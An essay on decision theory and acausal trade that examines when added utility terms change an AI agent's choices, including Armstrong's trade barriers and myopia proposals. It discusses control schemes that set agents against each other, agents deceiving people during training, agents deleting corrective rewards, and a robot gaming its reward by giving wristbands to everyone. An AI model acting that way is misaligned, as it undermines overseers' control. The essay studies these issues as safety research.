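Gallow illustrates the complaint with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the sure prize is $10,000 and the predictor is right only 51% of the time. The link strength is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so leaving the $10,000 is evidence for an extra 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 in expected winnings. An evidential decision theorist therefore leaves the $10,000, which Gallow thinks is plainly wrong.

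But Gallow thinks an agent should consider some of what its choice reveals. Suppose you must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. He is right 90% of the time about people who go to Damascus but only 60% of the time about people who go to Aleppo. An orthodox causal decision theorist who is nearly sure of going to one city prefers the other, so the theory's advice changes as soon as the agent starts to follow it.

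Gallow's remedy is to count news about how much better an act would make things than the alternative would, and to ignore news about how good things already were. If survival has a value of 10, someone who chooses Aleppo should expect to do 2 units worse than if they had chosen Damascus (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). Someone who chooses Damascus should expect to do 8 units worse than if they had chosen Aleppo (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10). Aleppo is the better choice because its expected shortfall is smaller.

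This revision gives no weight to an unchangeable term. In each possible state of the world, v adds the same amount to the value of both acts, so it cancels when we subtract one value from the other. Clippy would always do 1 unit better by defecting, and learning what it has chosen doesn't change that, so Clippy defects on Gallow's theory.

Evidential decision theorists have a reasonable defence of conditional expectations. To work out how much utility an act would give you, you want to consider only the worlds in which you perform it, and p(K|a) is how likely K is in those worlds. Isaacs and Levinstein reject evidential decision theory but grant that Newcomb's problem doesn't refute this defence. Functional decision theorists also take one box, but not because doing so is evidence that the money is there.

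They think another case does refute it. Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide John's fate. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. John then goes through two rounds in a cell, forgetting the first before the second, and a light flashes in each round. The light is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is red too. He is certain that he would make the same choice each time he saw red.

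John sees red. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that the coin landed tails. If he pays, he may have already rigged this flash, so it is weaker evidence of tails, and his probability of torture falls to between 50% and 90%. An evidential decision theorist who cares enough about torture therefore pays. Causal and functional decision theorists keep the dollar, because paying has no effect on the coin, and the coin does not depend on John's decision procedure either.

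Here v is whether John escapes torture. An evidential decision theorist gives v weight even though no copy or predictor is involved. But the argument relies on a disputed view of how people should form beliefs when they don't know which round they are in. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on a rival view, paying would not lower John's probability of torture.

Some evidential decision theorists try to avoid the charge by arguing that a reflective agent can tell which way it is leaning before it acts, and that this inclination may reveal everything the choice would reveal about the other player. If so, k is zero by the time the agent decides, and the agent defects like a causal reasoner. Gallow replies that agents don't always know their own beliefs and desires, that they may not know how these will lead to a choice, and that some people choose without thinking about it.

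### How each kind of agent fares

In Clippy's game, pairs of cooperating copies get 10 each and pairs of defecting copies get 1 each, just as one-boxers usually end up richer than two-boxers. Evidential decision theorists ask causal decision theorists why they aren't rich if they're so smart. In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) stress that everyone knows in advance which choice has the better average return, and they think it must therefore be rational to make that choice.

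Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answered that two-boxers never had a chance to get the million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports this answer with a version in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box only for people with blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take both. One-boxers will end up much richer, but only because of their eyes, and each of them has thrown away $1,000. Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are similarly rich because they have whatever feature of the brain the predictor looks for.

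Wells recognises that the analogy is imperfect. People usually know the colour of their eyes, so their choice gives them no new evidence about the contents of the box, and an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes too. In Newcomb's problem, the choice does give the agent new evidence about the contents.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the disagreement as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Erica averages $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. Chloe objects that Erica's boxes contain the million nine times as often as her own. With Chloe's boxes, Erica's method would average only $100,000, and with Erica's boxes, Chloe's method would average $901,000. Chloe's method therefore earns $1,000 more from the same boxes. She concludes that an agent's rationality should be judged by how much wealth it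 creates rather than how much it ends up with.

Erica would say that this comparison holds fixed what her choice is evidence about. Schwarz makes the opposite complaint about the argument from riches. Judging decision rules by average returns calculated with conditional probabilities assumes evidential decision theory from the start, so neither comparison is neutral.

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues against the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. He compares them with people in Frankfurt cases, which are examples from the free will debate. In these cases, someone does something of their own accord, but a hidden device would have made them do it if they had been about to do anything else. Defenders of these examples usually hold that the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees with them can't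 also make the claim about two-boxers.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a causal decision theorist loses money that anyone could have kept by not buying, so the loss can't be blamed on a lack of opportunity. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer picks therefore has a 25% chance of holding $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents.

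An evidential decision theorist buys nothing. A causal decision theorist reasons that at least one of the two boxes contains money, so at least one has a 50% or higher chance of containing it. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so the causal decision theorist buys it. If the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for 20 cents, a causal decision theorist who foresees buying a box will pay. This guarantees a loss of 20 cents, though refusing both offers would cost nothing.

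Causal decision theorists can reply that the seller can't predict a buyer who tosses a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that an orthodox causal decision theorist never has to prefer tossing a coin, and that the seller could empty both boxes if she saw the buyer toss one. The seller also doesn't need 75% accuracy, because any accuracy better than chance is enough with a suitable prize in place of the $3.

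Evidential decision theorists also have losses to explain. Wells imagines a box that contains either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, depending on a fair coin. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which brings no extra benefit. A perfect predictor controls a light. She turns it on if the box holds the cheque and she has predicted that the agent will take the box for free, and off if the box holds the bill and she has predicted that the agent will pay the $3,000. Otherwise she tosses a coin. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

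Suppose an evidential decision theorist looks and finds the light on. Paying for the box would prove that it holds the cheque, for a sure gain of $3,000, while taking it for nothing would leave a one in three chance of the bill, for an average gain of about $2,667. So she would pay. If the light is off, taking the box for nothing would prove that it holds the bill, for a loss of $4,000, while paying would mean an average loss of about $3,667. She would pay again. Because she can foresee wasting $3,000 whatever the light shows, she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing it and then takes the box for nothing. The box is worth $1,000 on average, so she loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box for nothing and gains $1,000 on average. This difference can't be explained by better opportunities, since a fair coin fills the box for everyone.

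Ahmed (2020) replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, where he distinguishes four decision problems that Wells's example might describe and argues that evidential decision theorists do at least as well in each. Part of his objection is that the two agents don't face the same first choice, because each knows that it will follow its own theory later. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, finds this odd coming from a defender of the original argument, because in Newcomb's problem too, one-boxers expect the million to be there and two-boxers expect it not to be.

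Weatherson also offers a case that avoids the complaint. An agent sees how a fair coin lands and chooses Up or Down. A demon who has predicted the agent's plan sees the choice but not the coin, and then guesses how the coin landed. The payoffs to the agent are:

| Coin | Choice | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
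| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

After heads, everybody chooses Up. After tails, an evidential decision theorist chooses Down and gets 44, because the demon expects this and guesses right. Up would have averaged only 34. But a plan of choosing Down after tails also lets the demon identify heads, so the evidential decision theorist averages (40 + 44)/2 = 42. An agent who follows Gallow's version of causal decision theory always chooses Up, so the demon learns nothing about the coin and has to guess at random. This agent averages (400 + 40 + 28 + 40)/4 = 127.

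Weatherson concludes that evidential decision theorists can't consistently use the argument from riches, not that Gallow is right. If we replace the 400 with any number below 60, the evidential decision theorist does better, even though the two agents disagree only about what to do after tails, when that payoff is no longer possible. Other versions of causal decision theory give the same answer as evidential decision theory in this case. Weatherson leaves open whether functional decision theorists can use the argument, since they judge whole policies instead of single acts.

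Lewis had already called the dispute a standoff. He wanted both sides to agree that a good enough predictor could make any kind of irrationality pay. But suppose a predictor announces that she will leave a million for anyone who makes the choice that is irrational by evidential decision theory. After her announcement, making that choice is strong evidence of getting the million, so it is no longer irrational by that theory. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that anyone could knowingly get rich by being irrational in their sense.

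In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes a theory that agrees with each side in some cases. He starts with a bet that Ahmed devised. In it, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do, and you can raise your arm or not. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together guarantee that you won't raise it. If P is true, you get $10 for raising your arm and $1 for not raising it. If P is false, you lose $1 for raising it and $10 for not raising it.

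The payoffs divide into u and v. Raising your arm adds $9 whether or not P is true, and the truth of P adds $11 whatever you do. You can't affect yesterday or the laws, so orthodox causal decision theorists ignore the $11 and raise their arms. But you are certain that P is true if you keep your arm down and false if you raise it. The link strength is 1, so keeping your arm down pays $1 and raising it loses $1. Ahmed and Kment both think you should keep it down.

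On Kment's explanation, an agent should consider only worlds in which everything outside its influence is as it actually is, and should assume that the act it is evaluating is possible in such a world. This amounts to using conditional expectations if facts outside the agent's influence determine its act, and causal expectations if they don't. An agent who is unsure should average the two, weighted by how likely it thinks each case is. On this view, a program that is certain its code settles its choice should give v its full conditional weight. A program that thinks there is only a 30% chance of this should give v 30% of that weight, if the link is equally strong.

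## Which equivalence results survive acausal reasoning

Armstrong made two claims in his 2014 post that are easy to confuse. The first is that u and u + v lead to the same decisions if no action the agent could take would change v. The second is that they lead to the same decisions if E(v|a) = E(v|b) for any two actions a and b available to the agent.

The claim about equal expectations is a theorem whose proof works for both conditional and causal expectations, so it still holds under acausal trade. The claim about unchangeable terms follows from the theorem only if a term that no action can change must have the same expected value whatever the agent does. This condition fails for Clippy's v, which Clippy can't change but expects to be 10 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects.

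### Conditioning and intervening

The commenter who objected to conditioning on the act identified the weak step in the argument. Armstrong could ignore the objection in his own example because choosing to bet on a fair coin is no evidence about how the coin will land.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the choice between conditional and causal expectations as a choice between conditioning on an act and intervening to bring it about. Intervening comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, in which we draw an arrow from each cause to its effects. To intervene on an act, we delete every arrow that leads into it. The act keeps its effects but no longer carries information about its usual causes.

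Suppose the brother and sister with the umbrellas had the same upbringing, which was equally likely to make them both cautious or both careless. The sister always carries an umbrella if they are cautious and never does if they are careless. The brother carries his on 80% of days if they are cautious and on 20% if they are careless. When he chooses to take his umbrella, he should be 80% sure that they are cautious, so E(v|a) is 8. Intervening treats his choice as if a friend had pushed the umbrella into his hand. He would then learn nothing about his upbringing, and the expected value of v would stay at 5.

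Everitt and colleagues think acts are fairly often evidence about things they do not affect, because spouses predict each other's faithfulness and employers predict whether their staff are trustworthy, usually better than chance. Someone who can read an artificial agent's source code may predict its behavior much more accurately.

Even so, such evidence need not be relevant to v. If the sister always carries an umbrella, her brother's choice is still evidence about their upbringing, but v is 10 whatever he chooses, so he can drop v.

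### The results one at a time

Changing a utility function from u to Du + C, with D positive, is safe whether the agent uses causal expectations, conditional expectations or updateless evaluation. But D has to multiply the whole function. If Clippy valued its own paperclips eleven times as much as before but Stapley's the same, defecting would be worth 11 and cooperating 10, so it would defect. Scale also matters when agents weigh their gains against each other's, so *Acausal trade*, the introduction to Armstrong's 2017 series, fixes one scale for each agent.

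Adding a literal constant is also safe. Its value is the same in every possible world, so evidence about which world is actual cannot change its expected value.

Adding a term v that no action can affect to an agent's utility function never changes the agent's choices if it uses causal expectations. If it uses conditional expectations, this is guaranteed only if the expected value of v is the same given each action the agent could choose.

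For the theorem about equal expectations, the expectations in the condition have to be of the same kind as those the agent uses to decide. Clippy's v has equal causal expectations and unequal conditional ones. The opposite can happen as well. Everitt and colleagues discuss a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, so that petting a kitten is evidence of infection. Suppose instead that a parasite gives its hosts a taste for a herb, and that the herb is good for everybody. Half of all people have the parasite. Of these, 75% eat the herb, compared with 25% of everyone else. Let v be a person's health:

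| | Eats the herb | Doesn't eat it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the parasite | 5 | 3 |
| Has no parasite | 9 | 7 |

The herb adds 2 units in both rows, so the causal expectations are 7 for eating it and 5 for leaving it. But someone who eats it is probably infected, so the conditional expectations are 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 9 = 6 for eating it and 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 7 = 6 for leaving it. An evidential decision theorist who knows nothing else about their own condition could therefore drop health from their utility function and decide by taste alone, but a causal decision theorist who did so might not eat the herb and would then lose the 2 units.

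Evidential decision theorists who face a series of choices must also decide how much to condition on. Everitt and colleagues found two natural versions of the theory, one that treats only the next action as evidence and one that uses the agent's whole future plan. Suppose Clippy must choose a colour for its factory before it chooses whether to cooperate. The colour alone gives no evidence about Stapley, but a plan to paint the factory blue and then cooperate does.

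### When the agent doesn't update

An updateless agent may have to consider a term that both causal and evidential decision theorists can ignore. In one version of counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000, provided she has predicted that the agent would give her $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and she asks for the $100.

Let v be the agent's winnings from heads. The agent has seen the coin, so it knows that v is 0 whether it pays or refuses. Its causal and conditional expectations of v are therefore the same for both acts, and it keeps the $100. Under the beliefs it held before the toss, however, a policy of paying adds 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 to the expected value of v and subtracts only 0.5 × $100 = $50 from that of u. An updateless agent therefore pays, as the 2021 post *Open Problems with Myopia* also observes.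 The theorem still holds for this agent if we replace acts with policies. The agent can drop v if the expected value of v, under its prior beliefs, is the same for every policy.

Armstrong later wrote a condition of this kind in terms of policies. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call an event "unriggable" if its probability after any history of observations and actions is the same whatever policy the agent follows. In their example of an event that an agent can rig, a robot at a concert venue is meant to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later serve drinks to people with wristbands. It earns 1 unit for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, and loses 1 whenever a human spot check finds that it gave a wristband to the wrong person or withheld one from the right person. Giving wristbands only to people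 who look like adults earns about 0.5 units per customer on average. The robot gives one to everybody instead, because that earns 0.99.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, the starting state is random and independent of the agent's policy, and the agent affects the world only through its actions. Everitt and colleagues call such models dualistic, because the environment contains no information about the agent except what comes through its actions. These models can't include a copy of the agent or a predictor that has read its code. Conditional and causal expectations therefore agree, and the agent can safely drop any term it can't affect from its utility function. This result depends on how the model is set up, so the proofs don't establish it for real agents that may have copies.

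### The correction for luck when the partner is a copy

The designer uses expectations to calculate the correction term T = E(u|e) − E(u|e,f), and the agent uses expectations to choose an act. If both use the same kind of expectation, the average correction is zero for every act, so T does not change the agent's choice.

Armstrong didn't apply T to agents whose choices are linked, so the calculation here is new. The test case is Clippy and Stapley, and the utility to correct is Clippy's total number of paperclips. Let f be what Stapley does. Clippy never learns f, but a utility function can depend on facts that the agent never learns.

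Suppose first that the designer uses expectations conditional on Clippy's own act. If Clippy cooperates, the expected number of paperclips is 10 both before and after we take f into account, because a perfect copy is certain to cooperate too. T is therefore 0 and the total is 10. If Clippy defects, the expected number is 1 both before and after, so T is again 0 and the total is 1. Clippy therefore cooperates, as it would without T.

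Now suppose the designer uses causal expectations, and thinks Stapley has a 50% chance of cooperating, whatever Clippy does. Before we take f into account, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and defecting is worth 1 + 5 = 6.

- If Clippy cooperates, so does Stapley. There are 10 paperclips, T is 5 − 10 = −5, and the total is 5.
- If Clippy defects, so does Stapley. There is 1 paperclip, T is 6 − 1 = 5, and the total is 6.

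Clippy now defects, though it still reasons with conditional expectations. This result doesn't depend on the 50% figure. If the designer thinks that Stapley will cooperate with probability q, the total is 10q for cooperating and 10q + 1 for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 whatever q is.

T subtracts what happened and puts the designer's forecast in its place. Once f settles the number of paperclips, the agent is left maximising that forecast, so the forecast determines what it does. This also works in reverse. A causal decision theorist whose T contains conditional expectations gets a total of 10 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever Stapley does, and so cooperates:

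| Clippy's own expectations | Expectations in T | Cooperate | Defect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Conditional | 10 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Conditional | Causal | 5 | 6 | Defect |
| Causal | Causal | 5 | 6 | Defect |
| Causal | Conditional | 10 | 1 | Cooperate |

Armstrong specified that T should correct only for external evidence, not for what the agent learns about its own actions. This distinction is hard to make for an agent with a copy, because Stapley's cooperation could count either as luck or as something Clippy already knew from its own choice. A designer who uses causal expectations treats it as luck and cancels it.

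With T included, these are the conditions under which each change is guaranteed to leave every decision the same:

| Change to u | Causal expectations | Conditional expectations | Updateless evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive D and add C | Always | Always | Always |
| Add a literal constant | Always | Always | Always |
| Add a v that no act can change | Always | If E(v\|a) is the same for every act | If the prior expectation of v is the same for every policy |
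| Add a v with equal expectations | If the causal expectations are equal | If the conditional expectations are equal | If the prior expectations are equal for every policy |
| Add T | If T uses causal expectations | If T uses conditional expectations | If T uses prior expectations for each policy |

### A utility function that blocks trade

Armstrong had a use for terms that look harmless but aren't. Many of his ideas for controlling artificial agents relied on setting them against each other, which would fail if the agents traded acausally. Building agents that follow causal decision theory may not prevent such trades for long. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that these agents would modify themselves, because agents that accept acausal deals do better in many situations. Armstrong also thought causal decision theory was unstable. In *Acausal trade barriers*, he changed what the agents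 value instead of their decision theory.

Let p be the number of paperclips, and let X be an event that switches Clippy on and is almost certain to happen. If it doesn't happen, Clippy never runs at all. Armstrong replaced p with

p′ = p − E(p|¬X),

where ¬X means that X does not happen. The subtracted term is the number of paperclips to expect in a world where nothing ever switched Clippy on. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is running, so it behaves the same way in that world.

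| Both agents | p | E(p\|¬X) | p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | about 10 | about 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Clippy cooperated when it compared 10 with 1, but it now compares roughly 0 with 1 and defects. Stapley also defects after the same change to its own utility function.

Armstrong remarked that the subtracted term "feels like a constant". Clippy cannot affect a world in which it never runs, so a causal decision theorist would make the same choices with p′ as with p. But Clippy's choice is evidence about Stapley's, and Stapley's choice determines how many paperclips there would be without Clippy. In this example the subtracted term is v, which leaves Clippy with u.

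The designer therefore has to write the formula into Clippy's utility function rather than a number. Suppose the designer estimates in advance that there would be 5 paperclips without Clippy, and subtracts the constant 5. Clippy then compares 5 with −4 and goes on cooperating. One reader, puzzled by the formula, wondered whether Armstrong had meant to multiply the subtracted term by the probability of ¬X. That would also have defeated the purpose, because if the probability were one in a thousand, cooperating would still be worth 10 − 0.01 = 9.99.

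The barrier holds even if the agents aren't perfect copies. If Stapley is only somewhat more likely to cooperate when Clippy does, the expected number of extra paperclips from Stapley is the same with or without X, so it still cancels.

*Open Problems with Myopia* cites this work as a possible way to build agents that reject acausal deals. The paper is about myopic agents, which never give up a reward now for a reward later. The hope is that such agents would have no reason to deceive people during training. In the paper's test case, pressing a button gives the current agent 1 unit and takes 10 from the next agent. A myopic agent should press. But if it reasons the same way as its predecessor, pressing is evidence that the predecessor pressed too. It therefore expects 1 − 10 = −9 from pressing and 0 from refraining, so it refrains, even though the predecessor has already acted.

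We can apply Armstrong's formula to this case if we assume the penalty counts whether or not the current agent ever runs. Without the current agent, the expected reward is −10 if its predecessor pressed and 0 if not. Subtracting this leaves −9 + 10 = 1 for pressing and 0 for refraining, so the agent presses.

An agent with p′ also has no reason to undo the change. If Clippy and Stapley both went back to their old utility functions, they would cooperate, and p′ would fall from 1 to about 0. Some other corrections give the agent no reason to keep them. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a one-off corrective reward that makes an agent indifferent to a change of goals, and admit that an agent could delete it without gaining or losing anything in expectation. They suggest making the correction slightly imperfect, so that the agent has a small reason to keep it. An agent could also delete T without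 expected gain or loss when T matches the agent's own expectations, since T's expected value is then zero.

### Readers' objections

One reader, Petter, complained that the result was trivial because anyone who specifies the utility functions can make the agents cooperate or defect. Armstrong answered that he hadn't taken away the 10 by hand. The formula removes whatever an agent gains from acausal trade and keeps what it achieves directly, without the designer having to know what those gains are. When Petter asked whether this made the result a tautology, Armstrong said that all of mathematics is tautological. I think his first answer is better, because a designer will rarely know what deals an agent might find.

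Another reader, Luke Somers, summed up the proposal as replacing "how much of X" with "how much of a positive impact on X I have". Armstrong agreed, adding that his version avoids having to define "I". Transfuturist thought this only moved the difficulty into defining X, since X has to be the event that switches on this particular agent. Armstrong replied that events are much easier to define than identity. For example, ¬X could be the event that someone presses the start button and the agent fails to turn on, which is very unlikely but still possible to condition on.

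Even a well-defined X can be a bad choice. Suppose the most likely reason for Clippy not to start is a power cut that would also stop Stapley. The world without Clippy would then contain no paperclips, whatever the two agents are disposed to do, so the subtracted term would be 0 and cooperating would again be worth 10. The designer needs an event that affects only Clippy, such as the failure of a randomising device inside its switch.

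*Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* raises a related worry about agents that plan as if some rare event had happened. Such an agent ignores most of what is likely to occur and forms strange beliefs about how the people around it will behave. Clippy is less prone to this problem because it plans for the ordinary world, in which X happens, and uses the rare one only to calculate what to subtract.

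Transfuturist also feared that the agent would replace all other paperclip makers with its own subagents to get credit for their output. Armstrong thought the formula ruled this out. If a factory would make 100 paperclips without Clippy, p′ is 100 − 100 = 0 whether Clippy leaves it alone or seizes it and makes the same 100 paperclips. The objection would succeed against a utility function that counted only the paperclips Clippy makes itself, because seizing the factory would then be worth 100.

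p′ also does not make Clippy indifferent to what happens after its destruction, which was another of Transfuturist's concerns. p′ compares the outcome with a world in which Clippy never started, so paperclips that exist because of Clippy count even after it is destroyed.

The barrier fails against partners who can find out whether Clippy is running. Armstrong gave this as the difference when Daniel Dewey asked how an agent with p′ would differ from one that values only what it directly causes. Suppose that if Clippy were not running, Stapley would notice with probability d and make a staple for itself instead of paperclips. If both agents are disposed to cooperate, the expected number of paperclips without Clippy is 10 × (1 − d), so p′ is 10d. Defecting is still worth 1. Clippy therefore cooperates if d is greater than 0.1, so the trade is restored even if the partner would notice Clippy's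 absence only one time in five.

Transfuturist then asked whether such partners could tell that Clippy had p′ and not p. Armstrong answered that they could estimate the probability, as in all acausal trade. Suppose Stapley has its original utility function and expects Clippy to return its cooperation only if Clippy has p. If the probability that Clippy has p′ is z, Stapley expects to gain 10 × (1 − z) staples by giving up 1, so it cooperates as long as z is below 0.9. A few agents with barriers would not deter such a partner, but many might. Armstrong later asked, half-jokingly, whether he had just imposed massive tariffs on the whole acausal trade network. Readers doubted it, partly because they thought there was little such trade to begin with.

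### Agents that might be in a simulation

In 2017 Armstrong addressed a gap in the scheme. If Clippy is a simulation, X happens inside the simulation, and whoever runs it can see X. Clippy and its simulators can then affect each other, so the barrier doesn't stop them from trading. Armstrong didn't object to that in itself. The problem arises if Clippy is in the real world but suspects that it is in a simulation run by beings with no causal connection to the real world. If it does what those beings would want, just in case, it is in effect trading with them acausally.

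His remedy was to make the agent care only about universes that roughly follow the known laws of physics, last for trillions of years and limit how fast information can travel. A simulation that met those conditions would effectively be real. The drawback is that the agent ignores anything miraculous. If the voice of God boomed from every electron in the universe, the agent would attribute it to a quantum fluke. The agent will also act badly if it really is in a simulation.

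A milder version multiplies the utility of each world by a number r between 0 and 1 that measures how realistic the world is. If the agent can't influence r, this has the same effect as changing its prior probabilities. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that it is in a simulation, and r is 0.01 for simulations and 1 for the real world. The weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the simulation and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the real world, so the agent acts as if it were about 92% sure that it is in the real world.

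Armstrong and O'Rourke proved a result for the extreme case, in which an agent gets the same reward c whatever it does if some event Z happens. If Z is unriggable, the agent behaves exactly as if it thought Z impossible. For instance, an agent whose reward is c whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent that is certain of tails. Its expected reward is

c × P(Z) + P(¬Z) × (its expected reward if Z doesn't happen),

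and since it can't change either probability, this is a positive affine transformation of what the disbelieving agent maximises.

This equivalence fails in the same way as the others if the agent's choice is evidence about Z. Let Stapley be an imperfect copy that matches Clippy's choice 90% of the time, and let Z be the event that Stapley defects. A Clippy that thinks Z is impossible expects 10 paperclips from cooperating and 11 from defecting, so it defects. A Clippy that gets c whenever Z happens, and uses conditional expectations, expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1c from cooperating and 0.1 × 11 + 0.9c from defecting. If c is 0, these are 9 and 1.1, and it cooperates. If c is 20, they are 11 and 19.1, and it defects. With causal expectations, c would add the same amount to both options, so the designer could set it to anything without changing Clippy's choice.

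## Distant places, settled facts and worlds without the agent

Clippy can't affect how many paperclips Stapley makes because Stapley is too far away. Other terms in an agent's utility function are out of its control for different reasons. A term may concern a *settled fact*, such as what Newcomb's predictor has already put in the opaque box, or a *ruled-out world*, a way things might have gone but didn't. An agent's own existence rules out some worlds. For example, a person who wonders how octopuses would fare in a universe without people knows that the actual universe is not like that.

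LessWrong's article *Acausal trade* covers cases where two trading partners are too far apart for light to travel between them, where one lives in the other's future, and where one exists only in a counterfactual world.

### Which terms each theory counts

An agent that uses causal expectations ignores the parts of its utility function that it can't change. An agent that uses conditional expectations can take some of them into account, because its choice can be evidence about a distant region or a past event it hasn't observed. But its choice can't be evidence about something it already knows for certain, which is why evidential decision theorists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem once they can see the million. Worlds that the agent has ruled out also don't affect its choice, because their probability is zero whatever it does.

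Updateless evaluation uses the agent's prior beliefs, so even known facts and ruled-out worlds can count:

| The term concerns | Causal expectations | Conditional expectations | Updateless evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distant region | No weight | Weight if the choice is evidence about it | Weight if it depends on the policy |
| A settled fact | No weight | Weight if the agent doesn't know the fact and the choice is evidence about it | Weight if it depends on the policy, even if the agent knows the fact |
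| A ruled-out world | No weight | No weight | Weight if the world had some prior probability and what happens in it depends on the policy |

Functional decision theorists also refuse to update, so the last column describes them too, as long as the dependence runs through their decision procedure.

### How a choice can bear on a settled fact

*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) tries to explain why it isn't absurd to consider something that is already settled. A constant program takes no input, so its code alone determines its output.

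Nesov used Vladimir Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem, in which the whole situation is a constant program. The program runs the agent's decision program once to fill the opaque box and again to determine which boxes the agent takes, then outputs the agent's winnings. The agent cannot change any part of this program, including its own code.

In a second version, the predictor uses a different program known to give the same output as the agent's. An agent that thinks it controls only the step where its own program runs will treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes. Nesov concluded that an agent should work out from the code what depends on its decision, rather than accept anyone else's list.

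The agent does so by looking for proofs. In this case it can prove two statements:

- If the agent takes one box, the program outputs 1,000,000.
- If the agent takes both boxes, the program outputs 1,000.

The agent then takes one box. The program's output was determined all along, but the agent didn't know what it was. Statements about the agent's own decision are unusual because the agent can make them true or false by deciding, and the program's output follows from them.

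Standard logic creates a difficulty here, because a false statement implies anything. If the agent in fact takes one box, "the agent takes both boxes" is false, so "if the agent takes both boxes, the program outputs 5,000,000" is true. An agent that could prove in advance that it would take one box could also prove this, and might then take both boxes to get the five million. Nesov answered that an agent normally can't prove what it will do before it decides. A commenter described a safeguard in which the agent performs any action as soon as it proves that it won't. A sound agent can then never find such a proof, because it would perform the action and make the proof's conclusion false.

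Another commenter asked why the agent couldn't put each possible action in place of its own program and run the simulation. Nesov pointed to the version with a second program, where replacing the agent's program leaves the predictor's unchanged, so the simulation gives the wrong answer. The same problem arises in *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026), which defines functional decision theory as a search through all possible policy programs for the one with the highest utility. If the environment contains a differently written program that gives the same output, the search has to change that program's output too.

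Most settled facts don't depend on the agent's decision in this way. For example, 17 × 19 is 323 whatever Clippy's program outputs, so a Clippy that cared about the product could drop that term. Nate Soares, who proposed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, suggests a further limit in *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, a set of comments to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He thinks a decision procedure can control only what comes after the first time something carries it out or reasons accurately about its result. Newcomb's predictor reasoned accurately about the procedure's result before filling the box, so the contents can depend on the procedure, but the weather a million years earlier can't.

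Evidential decision theorists don't accept this limit. In Ahmed's bet about determinism, they give weight to yesterday's state of the universe even though no predictor is involved. The bet would work just as well with the state a million years ago.

### If the total is already fixed

A broader objection is that everything is settled. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, and the branches together develop deterministically. The total number of paperclips across all branches is then fixed. An agent that cares about this total seems to have no reason to prefer one act over another, so perhaps it should care only about its own branch.

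Suppose a deterministic multiverse contains 1,000 pairs like Clippy and Stapley, all running the same decision program. If the program's output is "cooperate", each pair makes 10 paperclips and the total is 10,000. If the output is "defect", each pair makes 1 and the total is 1,000. The total is fixed either way, but the program's output determines whether it is 10,000 or 1,000. By cooperating, Clippy doesn't give up the chance to defect in a multiverse with 10,000 paperclips, because no such multiverse is possible.

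The objection would also rule out reasons for ordinary choices. In a deterministic universe with only one branch, it is already fixed whether a thirsty person will drink the glass of water in front of them, but they still have a reason to pick it up. Caring only about one's own branch doesn't avoid this problem, because what happens there is just as fixed. Anyone who thinks that ordinary choices matter in a deterministic world can't use determinism alone to dismiss v.

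A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still ignore v, because Clippy's cooperation doesn't cause Stapley's, whereas picking up the glass does cause the thirst to go away.

### Universes without humans

Armstrong's v is about universes without humans, which have been ruled out. It has the same value, C, in every universe that contains humans. He attached his caveat about acausal trade to this example but didn't explain how such trade would make a difference, and the analysis here is new.

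A human making a choice knows that humans exist. Whatever they choose, the universe contains humans and v is C, so E(v|a) is C for every act a.

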